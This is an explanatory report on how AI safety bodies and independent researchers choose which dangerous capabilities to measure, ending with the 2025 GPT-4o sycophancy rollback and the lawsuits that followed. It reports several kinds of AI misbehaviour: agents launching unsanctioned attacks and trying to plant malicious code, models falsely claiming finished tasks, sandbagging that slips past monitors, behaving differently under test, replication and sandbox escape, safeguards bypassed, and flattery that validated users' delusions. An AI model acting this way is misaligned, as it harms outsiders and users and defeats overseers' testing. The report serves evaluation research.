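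The breakdown also supports a stronger conclusion when models fail than when they pass. If every route to replication needs all four abilities, a model that lacks one of them probably can't replicate. But a model that passes every test separately might still fail to put the steps together in the real world. AISI therefore treats the benchmark as evidence that a model can't replicate, and doesn't claim that a high score proves it can.

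Even that use requires a complete diagram. A model might find a route that nobody drew, perhaps by persuading a person to run it. Open-weight models don't have to steal their weights. AISI also saw models claim to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. A low score can therefore be another case of weak elicitation.

AISI has published a longer comparison on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the top five models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at replicating onto new machines and staying there. The 60% average does not show this difference, so the score on the weakest ability is the better indicator to follow.

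AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no newer RepliBench scores. The published results predate Claude Mythos Preview and Astra, and probably understate what current models can do. In April 2025, AISI predicted that better image generation would substantially raise scores on the identity check. AISI may well have tested newer models without publishing the results, but outsiders now have little current data on a capability that was well measured about a year ago.

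Part of the reason may be that AISI shifted its attention to related abilities. In March 2026, it released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an AI agent can break out of its isolated test environment. A few months later, agents in one of AISI's routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was the incident mentioned earlier, in which a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

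RepliBench would not have predicted this, because it measures what a model can do when instructed, and nobody had instructed these agents to attack outsiders. AISI has since built a test for the tendency to attack without instruction. In September it reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own simulations, Astra had a perfect record of staying out of off-limits systems. Both results could be right, because the tests measured different behaviour, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

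### What AISI publishes

The broadest public view of AISI's work is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out on 18 December 2025 and draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It covers chemistry and biology, cyberattack, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society such as persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in finance. Three findings give a sense of the range:

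- The best models of late 2023 completed less than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%.
- People without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval not stated as such, but AISI gives a range of 2.8 to 7.9).
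- AISI's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. One system took them 10 minutes, while another, released six months later, took over 7 hours.

If a hypothetical 20% of the internet group had written a workable plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group had. That would be a large effect on planning, but Hong and colleagues found little sign that AI help got beginners through a whole sequence of laboratory work. AISI says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it has published few details.

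The report also covers sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned about doing this. It found none, though some models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. Models could sandbag when told to, and the monitors got worse at catching them as tasks became harder, so the search was least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a hidden ability would be most worrying.

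AISI deliberately omits some information, including the names of the models in its charts and the details of high-risk tests. It concentrates on social effects closely tied to what models can do and leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Criminal misuse has no chapter, although it is one of the six areas. AISI's early test in this area was fairly basic. It sent models many versions of questions about committing crimes and counted how often they gave a substantial answer. This measured the models' willingness to help, but not whether their help would be useful.

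AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its posts through October 2026 don't include a second one. At least nine of its roughly 40 posts between February and October were about cyber capability, and two were about chemistry or biology. These counts are weak evidence about how AISI divides its effort, because cyber results are easier to publish safely than biological ones.

### Europe and California: lists written into rules

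The European Union and California make companies do most of the testing, so their lists work differently. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has two steps for identifying systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.

In one fixed step, every developer that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. A company can't drop one because it thinks the evidence for it is weak.

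In the other step, the developer lists further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider what is known about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel. It then decides which of these risks are systemic, considering for instance how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. For every risk that remains, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

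The search is meant to keep dangers from being missed because nobody listed them. It resembles the search for unknown unknowns that OpenAI dropped from its framework, except that an outside body can make suggestions. Its weakness is that the company decides what the search has found, even though every addition means more work for it.

OpenAI's governance document of May 2026 suggests that the EU's fixed list of risks has more influence than the search for additional ones. The document's four risk categories are the same as the four on the EU's list, which is probably why OpenAI includes manipulation again. OpenAI may have searched for a fifth and found nothing that qualified, but the document gives outsiders little information for judging that.

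California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, has a closed list. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
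- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and handle these risks. A closed list is easier to enforce, because a company knows in advance what it has to cover. But this list leaves out manipulation and any harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents. Lawmakers would have to amend the law to add them, which is much slower than revising a research agenda.

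### The United States: priorities from the administration

The US counterpart of AISI, based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, as SSTI reported, adjusted its priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in government. By October 2026, "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in the name. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort to change how the public sees the technology.

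NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current tasks. The center leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems. Its tasks also include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

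In March 2026, NIST (2026) summarised the center's work as five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of these is a dangerous capability, though supporting secure deployment could include testing for several such capabilities.

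A separate, more secretive process covers cyberattack capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it in detail, as set out in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before their first release to trusted partners.

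The table compares the four lists.

| Risk | UK institute | EU code | California's SB 53 | US center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Under dual-use science, details withheld | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Named, if the AI acts without oversight | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
| Manipulation | Named | Named | Not named | Foreign influence only |
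| Wider disruption of society | Named | Possible through the search | Not named | Not named |

### Evidence, mandate or secret information

All four lists include cyberattack and weapons, the areas where evidence about capability is strongest. The agreement is mildly reassuring because these governments have very different politics, but their choices weren't independent, since officials read the same research and talk to the same companies.

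Political mandate explains more of the choices further down the table. The UK stopped focusing on bias when ministers redefined the institute's purpose. Loss of control is a priority for the UK government but is not named by the US government, although both can read the same RepliBench results and their institutes test models together. The two governments seem to disagree about whether a government should work on a danger before anyone has demonstrated it.

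One argument for the American answer is that agencies are more likely to act on a danger they have seen, while testers who look for speculative dangers may find little. The words "such as" also give the center some discretion. But a rule that favours demonstrable risks will tend to leave out rare and very large ones, like capability B in the earlier example, and it makes early warning harder almost by definition. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing hacking ability in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had demonstrated the danger by breaching companies.

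Evidence has more influence once a subject is on a list. AISI built new tests after its own agents misbehaved. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI also turned to risks that arise while a model is still in development, though this work followed a commitment the Prime Minister had made three weeks earlier.

Governments' clearest advantage is access to secret information. Their scientists can study subjects, such as nuclear weapons, that are largely closed to OpenAI. Keeping tests secret also stops developers from training models to pass them and attackers from learning which steps matter most, but it prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets and applies the American cyber standard, and proposes that research centres with security clearance check the work. This would keep the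 benchmark secret, and the burden should be small compared with the harm of wrongly clearing a dangerous model.

Keeping the rules secret as well as the tests is harder to defend. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the August framework was still unpublished. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. AISI withholds its methods for dual-use science but says publicly that the subject is a priority. That disclosure gives attackers almost no help, and it lets everyone else see if AISI drops the subject as a priority.

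## How independent researchers choose what to measure

Most independent researchers have no access to state secrets and little access to unreleased models. A group with a dozen staff can't usefully run a smaller copy of AISI's programme, because nobody would learn much from thin coverage of six risk areas. It can instead track one general measure of ability, map the milestones on the way to a particular danger, or have an AI search for abilities without a predefined list.

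### One general measure: METR's time horizon

METR, the non-profit whose software tasks AISI compared with its own, is best known for measuring models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and a model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

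METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates how long a task takes a human. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4).

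The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simple form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on a 3-hour task, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less. So nobody could rely on a model to finish tasks as long as its headline horizon. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but says that measuring 99% horizons would require many more very short tasks.

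The average also hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR once estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated how fast the horizon was growing.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
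|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's new tasks made recent progress look faster, partly because they changed the scores of models it had already tested. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that it probably measures something slightly different.

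The tasks are nearly too easy for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new set. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this guess was much too low.

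The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the two faster growth rates in the table, that range equals 11 to 16 months of progress, so anyone who tied a capability threshold to this estimate could be a year early or late. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

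One reason is that long tasks are scarce and expensive. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The times for the rest were estimates. METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted those attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

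METR also suspects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors start each task unfamiliar with the project, and someone who already knew it would probably finish sooner.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in the horizon could partly reflect a model passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

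METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

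### Why METR follows autonomy

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR says it aims to find better predictors of the abilities that could lead to loss of control. To copy itself across the internet, run a network intrusion or do AI research without supervision, a model has to sustain a long piece of work and recover from its own mistakes. One measure of that skill is relevant to all three dangers, which saves a small group work. Even so, a single evaluation typically takes METR one to two weeks, because staff have to get the model working properly, rerun broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. METR prioritizes measurements that people will use to assess autonomy risks, and it skips some notable models.

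The tasks are also easy to score because a computer can check most of the answers, but this biases the measure towards tidy problems. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

A general measure provides little evidence about any particular danger. The task set contains no laboratory biology or persuasion, so a 12-hour horizon is no evidence either way about whether a model could help somebody grow a virus. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

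The time horizon is a better guide to how fast an ability is growing than to its current level. For example, the time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks doubled at close to the same rate as on METR's software tasks. A team setting an alert threshold could reasonably use METR's growth rate to calculate its safety margin, but it would still need its own test of the dangerous capability to know where a model stands today.

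### Mapping milestones: artificial canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes looking for AI milestones that could serve as early warnings, as canaries once did for bad air in coal mines. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that existing expert surveys gave dates for distant events but no signs to look for in the meantime, and that projects tracking AI progress rarely examined which kinds of progress mattered most.

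Their method starts from a feared or hoped-for event and has three steps:

1. Experts name the milestones on the way to it. The organisers ask each expert only about things that person knows. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limitations of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone.
2. The experts draw arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They argue about the arrows in a workshop and vote if they can't agree.
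3. They pick out the milestones that unlock many others, and any bottleneck that every route has to pass through. These are the canaries.

To illustrate the last step, suppose researchers fear an AI that runs telephone fraud with no human help, and a workshop produces six milestones.

| Milestone | Builds directly on | Later milestones that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Speaks naturally in a live call | None | B, C, E, F |
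| B. Imitates a relative's voice | A | E, F |
| C. Copes with interruptions and awkward questions | A | E, F |
| D. Finds a victim's personal details online | None | E, F |
| E. Talks a victim into sending money | B, C, D | F |
| F. Runs the whole fraud unaided | E | None |

Natural speech (A) is a canary because more milestones depend on it than on any other. Persuading people to hand over money (E) is also a canary, because every route to the fraud (F) passes through it. Natural speech would give police and banks the longest warning, but it might arrive years before the fraud or lead mostly to better customer service. A model that can persuade people to hand over money is a much surer sign of fraud, but leaves hardly any time to prepare. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather accept some false alarms than miss something important, so they would presumably monitor both.

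Suppose a workshop participant points out that many frauds happen by text message. E would no longer need A, B or C, and an AI could reach F without making a call. Because the diagram left out that route, its best early warning would cover only fraud by phone call. AISI's diagrams of autonomous replication have the same weakness, although AISI uses them to break a danger into parts it can test now, while the canaries are meant to warn of abilities that don't exist yet.

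Cremer and Whittlestone based an illustrative diagram on interviews with 25 experts about what was keeping AI from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They drew the arrows between capabilities themselves and call the result far from definitive. From the diagram, they identified three candidate canaries, or early warning signs: representations that separate the parts of an input so that a model can recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things it can't observe directly, such as other people's intentions.

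Nobody appears to have tested such warnings against later events. Cremer and Whittlestone left that to future work, and their three candidates would be hard to test this way. For example, they expected the first to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning, and models have since become good at both. But it describes how a model represents information internally, and without the agreed test that any warning sign needs, people could argue indefinitely about the year in which models acquired it.

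Their other illustration, the manipulation of elections, can be roughly checked against later events. Cremer and Whittlestone assumed, for the sake of the example, that the poor language skills of social media bots were a key bottleneck. Targeted voters tended to leave a conversation once they realised they were talking to a bot. That bottleneck has largely gone. By 2026, AI was changing more minds in text conversations than world-champion debaters were, yet Tadepalli found no sign that campaigns were using it to visible effect. If the workshop had chosen language ability as its canary, the warning would have been right about the technology but, so far, mostly wrong about elections. It seems harder to reach voters and hold their attention than they assumed in the example.

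This suggests including obstacles outside the technology in the graph, since a graph of only AI milestones will tend to predict harm as soon as the AI is good enough. But this doesn't refute the method, because a real workshop would have interviewed people who run influence campaigns, and they might have named attention as a bottleneck.

The method has two further limits that are harder to fix. The organisers must choose the event before they start, and the method doesn't help them choose it. It also assumes a delay between the canary and the event. If one new training method produces several milestones at once, as general improvements did for Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills, the canary may appear at the same time as the event.

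### Searching without a list

In 2025, Lu, Hu and Clune introduced automated capability discovery, in which one model, called the scientist, invents tasks for a second model to attempt. The second model can be a copy of the first. Each task comes with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. After each attempt, the scientist uses the record of earlier tasks to invent a different one. Researchers therefore don't need to choose a danger or a fixed set of tasks in advance.

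Lu, Hu and Clune tried this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The method produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broad areas of ability and failure. They also surveyed people to check the automated scoring, which agreed closely with human judgements.

An automated search for new tasks appeals to groups that have plenty of ideas for using computers but little money for staff. It might also fill gaps like those that Prandi and colleagues found in public benchmarks. But Lu, Hu and Clune mainly showed that it can invent more tasks than one team could easily think of, which is weaker evidence of its usefulness than catching a dangerous ability that existing tests had missed.

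Someone also has to check the surprising successes, because most of them may be scoring errors. Suppose a scientist invents 2,000 tasks that look too hard for a model, and the model can do 20 of them. If the automatic scorer wrongly passes 5% of the failures, it reports 99 false successes along with the 20 real ones. Only about one in six reported successes would be real, even though the scorer is right about 95% of the time.

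For its November measurements, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is harder than inventing a short puzzle, so this result doesn't show that automated discovery fails. But it suggests that models are still much better at producing tests than at identifying which ones matter, and small teams most need help with the latter.

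The model that invents the tasks also limits the search. It may never propose a task that tests an ability missing from its training data, and a model trained to avoid dangerous subjects may avoid the tasks a safety team wants. Analysing what users ask models to do would avoid some of these limits, but the conversations belong to the companies.

### What each strategy leaves out

| | Time horizon | Canaries | Automated discovery |
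|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | One to two weeks per model, plus paying people to do long tasks | Experts' time, with no access to a model needed | Computing, plus people to check surprises |
| Coverage | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | One event, chosen beforehand | Whatever the inventing model thinks of |
| Likeliest miss | Listed but not measured | Never listed | Measured with weak elicitation |

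METR's main measure doesn't cover persuasion or biology, though its staff know that both could be dangerous. A canaries workshop can miss a danger because nobody chose it as the event. Automated discovery may find the right task but still mismeasure how well a model can do it, because nobody can spend a week drawing out a model's best performance on each of several thousand tasks. METR does that work for one set of tasks, trying out tools and instructions on a small practice set before the real test.

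If a small group could pick only one method, the time horizon would be the strongest choice. It covers models going back to 2019, and METR publishes the data, so outsiders could find the measure's weaknesses. The canaries method needs far fewer resources and is better suited to a single feared event, but nobody yet knows how often its warnings come true. Automated discovery is most useful for suggesting candidates to a team that has time to follow them up.

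None of the three does much about dangers that someone has seen but not acted on. An outside group can publish an alarming result, but it can't hold back a release. To influence that decision, it usually needs access to the same information as the company.

### What outsiders can check

METR has recently had two quite different kinds of inside access to Anthropic. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review relatively lightweight.

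Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into separate claims, for instance that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that experience with earlier models is reassuring. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion.

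Jurkovic and colleagues thought the conclusion was probably right but weakly argued. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low will stop holding as models become more capable, which matters to anyone relying on the conclusion.

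But the reviewers relied on what Anthropic had chosen to write. From a report alone, they could not run the monitoring system, test the models or find a worrying result that was missing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they took on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and that they had less access than the announcement described. They expect different terms for future reviews.

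A few weeks later, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the company shared, which included training data on computing use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase.

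METR could hardly have found the acceleration by testing public models alone. Mowshowitz points out that with only those models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. This seriously limits the time horizon as an early warning, because outsiders normally measure a model after its developer has already been using it.

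METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk, but readers could check only part of the reasoning behind them.

A disagreement about thresholds shows why redacted evidence matters to independent researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly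 the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted version, reads the published evidence as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Most of the evidence that might settle the question is redacted.

Companies have a fair case for keeping some of their evidence secret, since details that help a rival go faster could make everyone less safe. It would be better to let a second group of outsiders read the full evidence under the same confidentiality, much as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed for the American cyber benchmark, because two independent readings would be considerably more useful than one.

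The terms of publication matter almost as much as the access. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to redact any part or veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. But when a company has a veto, the public may never hear about a review that went badly, so a series of published reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. For the November reports, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A company gives up very little by granting this right, and readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

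## Sycophancy and emotional reliance: harms noticed after release

Sometimes the public notices a problem that testers have not measured. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. A related worry is *emotional reliance*, in which someone becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

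### Five days in April

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework, which no longer covered persuasion, on 15 April. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

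OpenAI found that, as well as flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The framework revision probably made no difference, because a persuasion test measures how far a model can change someone's mind, and this model mostly agreed with what people already thought.

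### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding their replies according to several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

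Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to approval could pass separate tests but together produce a model that flatters users.

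OpenAI's review describes the checks it ran before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
| Expert testers | What the model is like to talk to | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
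| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | Flattery and excessive agreement | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But the expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

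The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then used their approval to judge it. A model that pleased users by flattering them would do well in such a trial, even though the flattery was the problem.

### The signs beforehand

Research on sycophancy was a clear warning. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. It also found that people sometimes preferred a convincing reply that agreed with them to a correct one. These findings were directly relevant to a company about to give user approval more influence over training, though they didn't show that anyone would come to harm.

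Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, gave a weak sign of harm. In a four-week trial with about 1,000 people, those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants largely chose how long to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. OpenAI had also mentioned in GPT-4o's August 2024 safety report that some early testers talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it.

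Reports about companion chatbots were more serious. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The lawsuit was a clear warning to companies selling companionship, but probably a weak sign for OpenAI, because ChatGPT was a general assistant and OpenAI says it had seen less use of it for deeply personal advice a year earlier.

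Individual posts from people who thought ChatGPT had flattered them or encouraged a relative's delusions would have looked like noise, because among hundreds of millions of users, some will develop delusions in any given week whatever software they use. A count of such posts over several months would have been more informative than any single post.

OpenAI could have acted on the clear warning without foreseeing a death. A basic sycophancy test is easy to run. Testers ask a model the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and check whether the answer changes to match.

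### Reports of harm and the lawsuits

More reports followed the rollback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) responded to a New York Times article about people who had spiralled after asking a chatbot questions. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

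Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. They accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The accusation concerns the model in general, not just the April update, so if it is right, the version that OpenAI restored was also unsafe, and the rollback removed only the worst of the problem. In December, the heirs of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft, Fortune reported, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself.

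A San Francisco court is handling many of these cases together. It had coordinated twelve by February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

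Other cases are going ahead separately. In April, a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a wrongful death suit (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

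### How many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of distress or attachment in a given week (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The last column below applies these percentages to the 500 million weekly users that the company had reported in April.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
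|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones when a condition is this rare. The first two rows also don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, since people have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without it. To find out whether ChatGPT contributed, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who use different models, or the same people over time. It doesn't appear to have published newer estimates.

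Independent researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 patients (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In 64% of these cases, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have set off new ones.

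This rate is about a fifth of OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, even though everyone in the Vanderbilt study was a patient. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted possible symptoms whatever their cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted only cases in which a clinician had written something about AI. Clinicians who never asked about chatbots would have missed some cases, so the true rate is probably higher than 0.013%.

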